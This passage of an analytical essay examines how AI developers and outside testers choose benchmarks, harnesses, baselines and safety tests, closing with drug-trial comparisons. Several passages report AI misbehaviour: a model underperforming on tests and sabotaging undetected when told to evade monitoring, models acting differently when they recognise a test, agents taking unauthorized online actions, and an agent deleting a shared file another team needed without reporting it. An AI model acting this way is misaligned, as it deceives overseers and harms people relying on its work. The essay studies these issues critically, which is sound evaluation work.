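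These are good reasons, and the two problems are worse together than either is alone. Suppose the tests wrongly reject correct solutions to a tenth of the problems. A model that solves everything without having seen the answers will score about 90%. One that scores 95% has probably memorized some of the particular solutions the tests expect. Near the top of the ranking, a higher score could then reflect more exposure to the answers rather than more skill.

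Retiring a bad test is better than continuing to report it. But almost every old benchmark has some contamination and some faulty items, so a developer can usually find a defensible reason to drop one, and it has more motive to look for a reason when its model is behind. I know of no evidence that OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified because its model was behind.

### Two best models for science

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released flagship models in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model as "setting a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". About a week later, OpenAI called its model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the best in the world for scientists, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

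Each company could point to a benchmark. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra leads on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research workflows, and Fable 5.2 leads on the hard questions of CritPt, which tests reasoning in physics. The disagreement continues outside science:

| Artificial Analysis result, November 2026 | First | Second |
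|---|---|---|
| General index | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Physics reasoning | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Factual knowledge | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Building interactive 3D scenes | GPT-6.2 Astra (1318) | Claude Fable 5.2 (1271) |
| Robotics | GPT-6.2 Astra (79) | GPT-6.2 Sol (78) |

GPT-6.2 Sol is OpenAI's cheaper model. A company could truthfully present either flagship as the best by picking two or three rows of this table. Two strong models swap places and no weak one rises to the top, as one would expect from earlier experiments.

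According to Newsroom America's account, OpenAI also chose different models to compare Astra with: Fable 5.2 on professional and legal tasks, and its own previous model on Terminal-Bench-Science. Developers rarely release a model that is worse than its predecessor, so a comparison with the previous model will usually favor the new model. The account contains no comparison with Gemini 4, although Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon a week earlier and it scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's general index, close behind Astra.

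Several of OpenAI's comparisons report cost alongside scores. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, OpenAI reported a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. Cost matters to buyers, but it is also OpenAI's strongest area. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's models offered most of the best available combinations of score and cost.

In the same comparison, Fable 5.2's leaderboard score leaves out nine tasks that it had handed to a fallback model. OpenAI's published margins put Fable 5.2 at about 59% and Astra at about 64.5%. If the benchmark has 150 tasks, Fable's score covers 141 of them. Counting the other nine as failures would lower it to 55.5%, and counting them as successes would raise it to 61.5%. Astra would still lead, by 3 to 9 points.

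### ARC-AGI-3 under two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit. A model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a human baseline. Official results come from semi-private games, which the public can't see but the AI developers' systems process during testing.

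In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to ARC Prize's harness, the software that connects a model to the test. After every move the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving only a record of moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarizes old material instead of deleting it. On the public games Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

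OpenAI argues that its models learn to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex run them that way, so a test that removes the reasoning after each move measures a setup that no ordinary customer uses.

ARC Prize replied that official scores come from one standard setup so that comparisons are fair, The Decoder reported. ARC Prize added in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, that the standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. It believes a future artificial general intelligence should manage under those conditions. It also accepted that it is fair to ask how well a model does with its developer's own memory features, and it now reports results from both the standard setup and one with those features, which it calls the Provider Adapter.

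The results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the setup can matter:

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes little difference with the adapter, where reporting the best of the six settings instead of their average adds only 1.6 points. It has a large effect on the standard harness, where, oddly, the model did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Some of this may be chance, because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

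OpenAI's release table listed Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. Only Astra's score came from the adapted setup, which a footnote disclosed. On the standard harness, Astra would still have led Opus 5 by 62.7% to 30.2%, so the mixed comparison exaggerated a real lead. ARC Prize corrected this on launch day by publishing both Astra scores, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

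By November, the choice of setup could change which model ranked higher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize figures in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. He gave Claude Fable 5.2's standard score as 79%. ARC Prize's results page lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the setup, but this is presumably the adapted score. If so, the two models can be compared in four ways, depending on which setup is used for each.

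| | Fable 5.2, standard (79%) | Fable 5.2, adapted (97.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra, standard (70.3%)** | Fable ahead by 9 points | Fable ahead by 27 |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted (100%)** | Astra ahead by 21 | Astra ahead by 2 |

The largest gaps are in the two mixed comparisons, which are hard to defend. This matches Parupudi's finding that a developer gains more from a rival's poor setup than from perfecting its own. A company could create such a gap without running the rival's model badly, by putting its own adapted score next to the rival's official one.

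Choosing between the two like-for-like comparisons is harder. A buyer should probably look at the adapted scores, because the memory features and other engineering around the model come with the product. The standard scores measure how well a model performs with a memory system it wasn't trained to use. I think ARC Prize's case for measuring this is reasonable, but the same interface is less familiar to some models than to others. The Decoder describes one dispute about this, over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's already had.

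There is also a practical argument for the standard harness, because with adapters the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all score between 97% and 100%, which makes them hard to tell apart.

Other people's harnesses can raise scores even further above the official ones. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened in the game. They reported 99% with two Claude models in July, when the best verified score was 7.8%. But those were public games, and when a game's score was below 80, they reran it with a different model or a higher effort setting and kept the higher score.

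Such a rule can raise scores by itself. Suppose a model scores 90 on a game half the time and 50 the other half, for an average of 70. Rerunning the same model once after every 50 and keeping the better result raises the average to 80. But the rule can't explain most of a rise to 99%, so most of that rise must have come from the harness.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can also test several versions of a model privately and publish the best score. The best-known evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., April 2025), which examined about two million Chatbot Arena contests between pairs of models, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few companies could test many private variants and decide which results to make public. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

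Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 15 points, too high. On the Arena's scale, a model rated 15 points above its opponent is expected to win about 52 contests in 100. That difference matters little to a user, but it can change which model ranks first.

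Real variants differ in quality, so picking the best one is partly ordinary product development. If the variants' true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will appear about 22 points above the average variant. About 11 of those points reflect a real difference in quality, and the rest are luck.

New votes reduce the part of a score that is due to luck. If the leaderboard keeps the votes from private testing and then collects three times as many after release, the 15-point error in the first example falls to about 4. The site's operators replied that fresh votes continued to come in after release, that any developer could use private testing, and that private testing helped companies find the version people liked best. They also disputed some of the paper's figures.

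The reply is fairly convincing about luck, but less so about a second advantage that Singh and colleagues described, which fresh votes don't remove. Developers receive data from the contests their models take part in. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with openly available weights had received about 30% between them. In a training experiment, adding Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a separate test with similar prompts. A model trained this way does please Arena voters more, and will continue to, but it may be no better for anyone else. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome too.

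Llama 4 had already shown that the tested version of a model could differ greatly from the released one. Meta announced a rating that put an experimental version second on the leaderboard. When the operators added the downloadable version, it ranked far lower. They said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their policy. Private testing continued, however. In August 2025, Google tested an image model on the site under the name "nano-banana" before announcing that the model was its own.

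### Paying for the test

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved around 2%. Epoch disclosed only after the announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding.

In January 2025 Epoch clarified that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions. Epoch was preparing a further holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the answers. Epoch staff also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

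A holdout set can reveal whether a model has memorized solutions. If it has, it should do much better on problems whose answers its developer holds than on equally hard problems whose answers the developer lacks. The comparison is of little use for detecting subtler advantages. A developer that can read the problems knows which areas of mathematics to work on and can check its progress on them, without training on any solutions. The holdout also has only 50 problems, so a moderate difference could be due to chance. If the true solving rate is 25%, the standard error on the holdout is about 6 percentage points.

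When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it on FrontierMath and got about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported in December. The gap wasn't evidence of memorization, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested, Epoch used a newer set of problems, and OpenAI may have let its model use more computing power. Still, anyone who bought o3 because of the 25% score would have been disappointed.

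By September 2026, OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath problems seemed to affect the results less than critics might have feared. On the revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 both scored 87.8%, though Anthropic had not commissioned the problems, so access to them can't account for most of GPT-6 Astra's score.

ARC Prize has a similar conflict of interest, because AI labs are among its donors. Its policy is to publish the donors' names, give them no access to its private or semi-private tasks, and exclude staff with an interest in a lab from decisions about testing it. This is better than disclosing the funding after the result. ARC Prize still depends on the labs' cooperation, because it must send its semi-private tasks through their systems. It requires the labs to agree not to retain the data, but still expects some leakage,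 so it replaces the benchmark about once a year.

### What outside testers can correct

Outside testers can fix a mixed comparison, as ARC Prize did by running GPT-6 Astra both ways. They can also supply missing scores and run tests a developer left out, as Artificial Analysis did in November. They can retest the released model, but they mostly can't examine a developer's private variants and abandoned benchmarks, and they can't count the results that went unpublished.

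Even testers with full access have to decide what they are testing. Claude Fable 5 refused some questions for safety reasons, including 9% of those in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of difficult academic questions. Anthropic offered an option that passed refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers included the older model's answers, and dropped significantly when they counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. The size of the effect varied, and on the overall index of Vals AI, another testing company, counting refusals as failures lowered a score of 75.14% by about a point at most.

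A figure that includes the fallback describes the service a customer gets, while one that excludes it describes Fable 5 itself. A biologist whose questions the model often refuses would want the figure without the fallback, or better, one for biology alone.

Independent testers also have budgets, and they can make exceptions to their own rules. ARC Prize's policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, and according to a note on the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it shows only systems that cost less than that. Every GPT-6 Astra run in the table above cost more, from about $17,000 to nearly $50,000. The exception is understandable because the leaderboard would have been much less useful without the strongest model, but a weaker model's developer might fairly ask for the same allowance.

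Outsiders can also choose a different scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026 by Kelly and colleagues at Google, used questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%.

Independent errors are enough to explain a drop of that size, since a model with a 97% chance of being right on each try will get five out of five 86% of the time. If the same few questions had caused all the errors, repetition would have made no difference. Single-try accuracy is a fair measure for someone who checks each answer, but a company that runs the same process thousands of times without checking would care more about consistency. The exam also has a selection effect, in the opposite direction from a developer's.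 It was built from questions that some model had already gotten wrong, so it probably makes models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general.

An outside organization can also ignore the established benchmarks and test models on the work it wants done. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from her employer, Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index. Epoch's work is research about AI, so models might do better or worse on the tasks of a law firm or a hospital.

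## Safety evaluations designed by AI developers

AI developers want high scores when they publish capability results, but they usually have a reason to want low scores when they test whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a network, or how often it deceives people. A low score on these safety tests lets them release the model with fewer restrictions. Developers report the tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and state in their safety frameworks what they will do if a score is too high.

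Parupudi's experiments with test setups showed that making a model do worse than it can is much easier than making it do better. A developer that chooses the setup can therefore do little to make its model look more capable, but it could hide most of what the model knows to make it look harmless.

Developers also have reasons to avoid a low score. Skill at finding security flaws attracts customers, and a developer that understates a danger may have to explain itself later. A high score also doesn't necessarily prevent a release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" abilities, the top level in its framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 as its first model at that level. The company added safeguards and, as it had said it would,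 limited access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

### Harms and tasks

Developers disagree about which harms should be grounds for delaying a release. OpenAI listed persuasion among the tracked risks in its 2023 Preparedness Framework but moved it to other policies in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Either decision is defensible, but a very manipulative model would then have faced a formal threshold only at Google DeepMind.

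The choice of tasks can favor a new model even if nobody intends it to. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested responses to harmful requests on difficult conversations from real use, built around cases that its existing models handled badly. It also assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. Attacker models wrote these prompts under instructions to break earlier GPT models.

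Suppose an old and a new model are equally safe. Each mishandles 10% of hard conversations, and half of the conversations the new model mishandles are also mishandled by the old one. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 50%. A test made up of the new model's failures would reverse the scores. OpenAI warns that older models' low scores on its jailbreak set are "expected" and don't represent ordinary traffic. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. This helps show that Astra did not simply learn particular attacks, but it doesn't remove the advantage Astra gets from being tested on older models' failures.

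Other tests in the card are less open to this objection. In one, attackers adapt to each model's answers, and Astra also improved on its predecessors. In another, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks resemble at least one real deployment distribution, and only OpenAI has the records to build such a test.

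OpenAI has also retired two older tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in a web page or document to take over an agent, because recent models nearly always pass them. Retiring them is sensible for measuring progress, but a test that every model passes can still be worth running for safety, since a later model might fail it.

### Which version of the model

A developer can test a bare model or the complete product, including its filters and monitors. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have different levels of safeguards, and Fable, the version for general use, has extra ones that prevent it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A test of Mythos is therefore better evidence of what the model can do, while a test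 of Fable is better evidence of what the public can get out of it.

OpenAI used both approaches in the Astra card. It ran the main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks without the product's safeguards, which should make the model look worse than the product. It ran the tests for users under 18 with that age group's protections in place. Both approaches are reasonable, but a reader can't compare the two sets of scores as if they came from the same system.

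The tested version may also differ from the released one because training continues. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. Assessors who receive both have more time to test and can still examine the version intended for release.

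### How hard to try

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full abilities. It includes writing good prompts, providing tools, allowing many attempts and sometimes training the model further. In a dangerous-capability test, poor elicitation lowers the score, which makes the model look safer.

The number of attempts alone can change an evaluation's conclusion. OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, averaged over single attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once against Sol 98% of the time and against Astra 19% of the time. Both measures show a large improvement, but Astra appears much less safe when measured over 100 attempts. OpenAI does report how results worsen with more attempts for its adaptive attackers.

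OpenAI put much more effort than usual into testing its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. Because anyone could download and retrain the models, the company trained its own copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Even these copies did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability threshold. This is stronger evidence that the models fall below that threshold than a test of the ordinary versions would have been, though a determined attacker might find better training methods.

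The best reason to keep developers involved is that they can help with elicitation. An outsider may run a model without features it normally relies on, as in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3. In a test of biological weapons skills, that would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

Models sometimes recognize that they are in a test and behave differently, which limits any test set, whoever chose it.

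### Thresholds and baselines

Developers need a threshold to base a decision on a test result, and the frameworks mostly define thresholds in words. OpenAI explains its finding on Astra by saying that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection counts as "well-protected." METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed the gpt-oss tests and recommended that OpenAI provide clear criteria for its thresholds.

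Google DeepMind's 2025 framework adds a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability level. That year the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level but not the level itself. The lower threshold provides some margin if a test underestimates a model, but the developer still decides where to set that threshold.

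The comparison group can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose novices attempt a laboratory task that stands in for part of making a biological weapon. They succeed 20% of the time with web search, 30% with last year's model and 33% with the new one. The new model raises their success rate by 13 percentage points over web search, or by 3 over last year's model.

Both figures are useful. If last year's model will stay available whatever happens, releasing the new one adds 3 points. AI models have added 13 points altogether. Using each model as the baseline for the next can leave a large total increase unmeasured. After three more releases, each 3 points better than the last, novices would succeed 42% of the time. That would be 22 points above web search, even though no release since the first would have added more than 3.

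The smaller difference is also much harder to detect. With 100 novices in each group, a study has about a 56% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points, but only about a 7% chance of detecting one of 3 points. An 80% chance would take roughly 180 people per group for the 13-point difference and 3,800 for the 3-point difference. A small safety study will therefore usually find "no significant increase", the result that favors release, whereas a small study makes it harder for a company to show that its product works.

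For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's April 2025 framework measures the help a model gives to novices against the "baseline of tools available in 2021", so gains from successive models add up instead of disappearing into a moving baseline. This baseline is hard to recreate in a test because search engines now give AI-written answers, which participants in the web-search group would have to avoid.

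Anthropic's summaries show how much the choice of comparison affects the message. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier compared with its more capable models. It also reports a very low alignment risk, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Anthropic was right to include both comparisons, because a reader who saw only the first would think that nothing had changed, while someone upgrading from the previous Sonnet is getting a somewhat riskier model.

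Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses as its baseline Claude Fable 5, a released model that Anthropic considers at least as capable overall. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, and it found no new concerning properties in Opus 5. Using this baseline saves a lot of repeated work, but any mistake about Fable 5 could carry over to Opus 5. A less capable model can also add risk in a particular field if its safeguards there are weaker.

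### Outside testers and their terms

Developers have shown some outsiders evidence that the public can't see. Whether this corrects for the developers' choices depends on what the outsiders may see, how long they have to examine it and what they may publish.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators access like that of its employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The legal scholar Evelyn Aswad, however, asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether the approach would create meaningful oversight.

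OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organizations whose staff would work inside the company. Two of them have described their terms.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
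| Access | Scoped, across training, evaluations and internal deployment | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and documents |
| May describe its limits in public | Yes | Yes |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of their pilots, Transluce's in more detail. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on any request for further access, and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

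These terms let OpenAI control much of the selection. Transluce can judge whether the tests it sees are sound, but it may know little about how they differ from the ones it doesn't see. However, it accepts no payment for the pilot, keeps editorial control, and will send an unredacted report to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which is valuable because readers of a selected result rarely learn anything about what they weren't shown.

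Safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment, but he welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. The harsher criticism may prove premature, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

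OpenAI has also published the subjects it wants outside assessors to work on. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before the findings are published. Fixing a dangerous flaw before announcing it is good for safety, but a report could then describe only the repaired system, so readers need to know what the assessor found at first.

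Assessors who are independent of developers' money are hard to find in such a small field. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, as personal donations without conditions. It took no money from the companies themselves. An assessor with those finances might judge Anthropic too leniently, or be suspected of judging OpenAI too harshly, though there is no evidence that Transluce has done either.

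### Do the reports support their conclusions?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman examined reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He argued that the companies often reported that their models did well on biology or cybersecurity tests without explaining why these results indicated safety, and that poor elicitation probably led them to underestimate what their models could do. He objected mostly to how the companies drew conclusions from the scores. If a model beats experts on a test of laboratory knowledge, its developer may still have good reasons to think it can't guide a novice through the work, but the developer has to explain those reasons.

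For Astra, OpenAI conceded that the model has dangerous cybersecurity abilities, so that criticism applies less there. The case for release depends instead on whether the safeguards work and whether the model behaves well, which are harder to establish with a fixed set of tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

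STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed standard for what developers should report about their tests, starting with chemical and biological ones. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Developers following the standard would explain which threat each test represents, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how people or other baselines scored, and how the results led to their conclusion. They would also state what result would have changed that conclusion. Naming that result in advance makes it harder to reinterpret a high score.

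Better reporting would let readers see most of the choices described here, including the baseline in the example above, but it wouldn't fix a poorly chosen task. Publishing a complete report could also be dangerous. Anthropic shares some evidence only with evaluators, citing misuse and commercial sensitivity.

METR has checked whether such secrecy is justified. For a 2025 report on the risk of Anthropic's models sabotaging the company's work, METR saw the redacted and unredacted drafts and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance (METR, 2025). It judged the redactions in a later report on Claude Opus 4.6 against four criteria (METR, 2026). For another report, on automated research, Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*,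 2026). Readers still have to trust METR, but it has much less to gain from a favorable answer than Anthropic does.

In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between an early draft and the published paper, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR reports that its conclusions stayed the same, but the deleted comparison was about how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice on thresholds.

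Developers do publish results that make them look bad. The Astra card reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. A company that wanted only reassuring results could have skipped those tests. Outsiders still cannot tell whether worse results went unpublished.

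### When someone else chooses the test

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Each gave the other access to versions with fewer safeguards, according to the TechCrunch report *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Anthropic focused on long simulated conversations in difficult or high-stakes situations. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic said designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team could explore them all.

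In its own tests, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. This is evidence that a developer's tests don't always favor its own models. But neither company's next release depended on the results, and the tests did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released.

OpenAI's tests exposed a disagreement about what counts as good behavior. In one set of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time when they were unsure, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more often and made more things up. Suppose one model answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 5 wrong, and another answers 95 and gets 30 wrong. The first wins if the score counts false statements and the second wins if it counts correct answers (65 against 25), so each company could have designed an honest test that its own model won.

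Government testers have chosen conditions that a developer might not. In cybersecurity tests, the UK AI Security Institute let agents use the live internet so that they worked more like real attackers. To measure underlying ability, it also turned off the filters that block cyberattacks. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents from both companies had taken unauthorized actions online in a UK evaluation. OpenAI replied that, in the incidents involving its own models, the settings "did not reflect ordinary deployment".

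The reply is accurate, but the findings are still relevant. The tests are poor evidence of how often a customer's agent will misbehave, but much better evidence of what could happen if the filters failed, or if someone stole the model and ran it without them. They also revealed a drawback of realistic tests, since agents on the live internet can affect people who never agreed to take part.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has gone furthest toward giving every developer the same test. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, covers 17 benchmarks that its own researchers wrote. The company keeps the test items private and promises to publish every result. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in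 a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan lists the figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, and the other three are in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

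The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is too large for the choice of scenarios to explain easily. To get Gemini 3.8 Flash below 8%, someone would have to remove at least 15 of the 25 scenarios. The choice matters much more near the top. Each scenario counts for 4 percentage points, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Claude Fable 5.2. If Fable got its score that way, replacing one scenario could put it level with GPT-6.2 Astra, but the change would make little difference if Fable cheats occasionally in many scenarios.

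The choice of models also affects how large the gap between developers appears. Press reports compared Astra with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the two differ by 62 points. Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model, differ by 7. The gap among Google's own models is much larger than the gap between its best model and OpenAI's.

Gray Swan's results are more independent than a developer's own tests, but the company also has interests in the outcome. It makes tools for attacking and testing AI systems, so results that show a serious problem are good advertising. It also worked with OpenAI on prompt-injection tests for the GPT-6 Astra card, and OpenAI's models scored best on the cheating benchmark. These interests could bias results in different directions, but nothing suggests that either affected the scores. There may be a more direct conflict elsewhere in the tracker, where Gray Swan added prompt-injection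 results on December 2 for a model labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The model is apparently Gray Swan's own version of Nvidia's Nemotron, so the company now seems to be grading its own product on a test it wrote.

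## Evidence from drug trials, pollution audits, car emissions and face recognition

Companies in older industries were testing their own products, or paying others to, long before AI developers began, and regulators in those industries have had time to change the rules and see the results. Drug trials show how sponsors choose what to compare their drugs with. An experiment with pollution audits tested whether auditors report more honestly when the audited party no longer picks them. Car emissions show what happens to a fixed, public test over time, and face recognition shows what a government can learn by running the test itself.

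### Rival drugs in each other's trials

Manufacturers of antipsychotic drugs often pay for trials that compare their own drug with a rival's. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of such trials, 33 of them with company funding. They removed the names and doses of the drugs from the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials and asked two physicians, who didn't know the sponsors, which drug came out ahead. The physicians judged the sponsor's drug to be ahead in 27 of the 30 abstracts, including 19 of the 21 that had passed peer review.

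Better drugs can't easily explain why sponsors won about nine in ten of these trials, because rival companies tested the same pairs of drugs. Heres and colleagues list trials of olanzapine against risperidone sponsored by Lilly, which makes olanzapine, and others sponsored by Janssen, which makes risperidone. If olanzapine were better, Lilly should win its own trials and Janssen should lose its own. With equal numbers of trials on each side, sponsors would win about half, whichever drug was better. The numbers weren't equal, and a company confident in its drug may run more trials, but that seems unlikely to produce so large a share of wins. Some of the wins were slight, though. A trial counted as a win even if its abstract called the drugs about equal but gave the sponsor's drug minor advantages.

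Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for choices that could have favored the sponsor, and found several that concerned the dose. Studies from the mid-1990s had suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses add side effects without adding benefit. Trials by its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg, while some other trials allowed up to 12 mg. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Raising the dose of one drug slowly can also put it at a disadvantage, because a short trial may end before the drug has had its full effect.

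The choice of patients could also bias a trial. Doctors had been prescribing risperidone for more than five years when some of the newer drugs entered trials against it. A trial that admits patients who have already failed to respond to risperidone will make it look weak, and reports seldom stated whether the trial had excluded such patients.

Some trials tested only whether the sponsor's drug was not much worse than the rival. In two of them, a drug could count as equivalent if it kept just over 60% of the rival's effect. For example, if the rival lowered a symptom score by 20 points, lowering it by a little more than 12 was enough. Finally, some reports described favorable results in detail but mentioned unfavorable ones only in a brief sentence at the end, or left them out.

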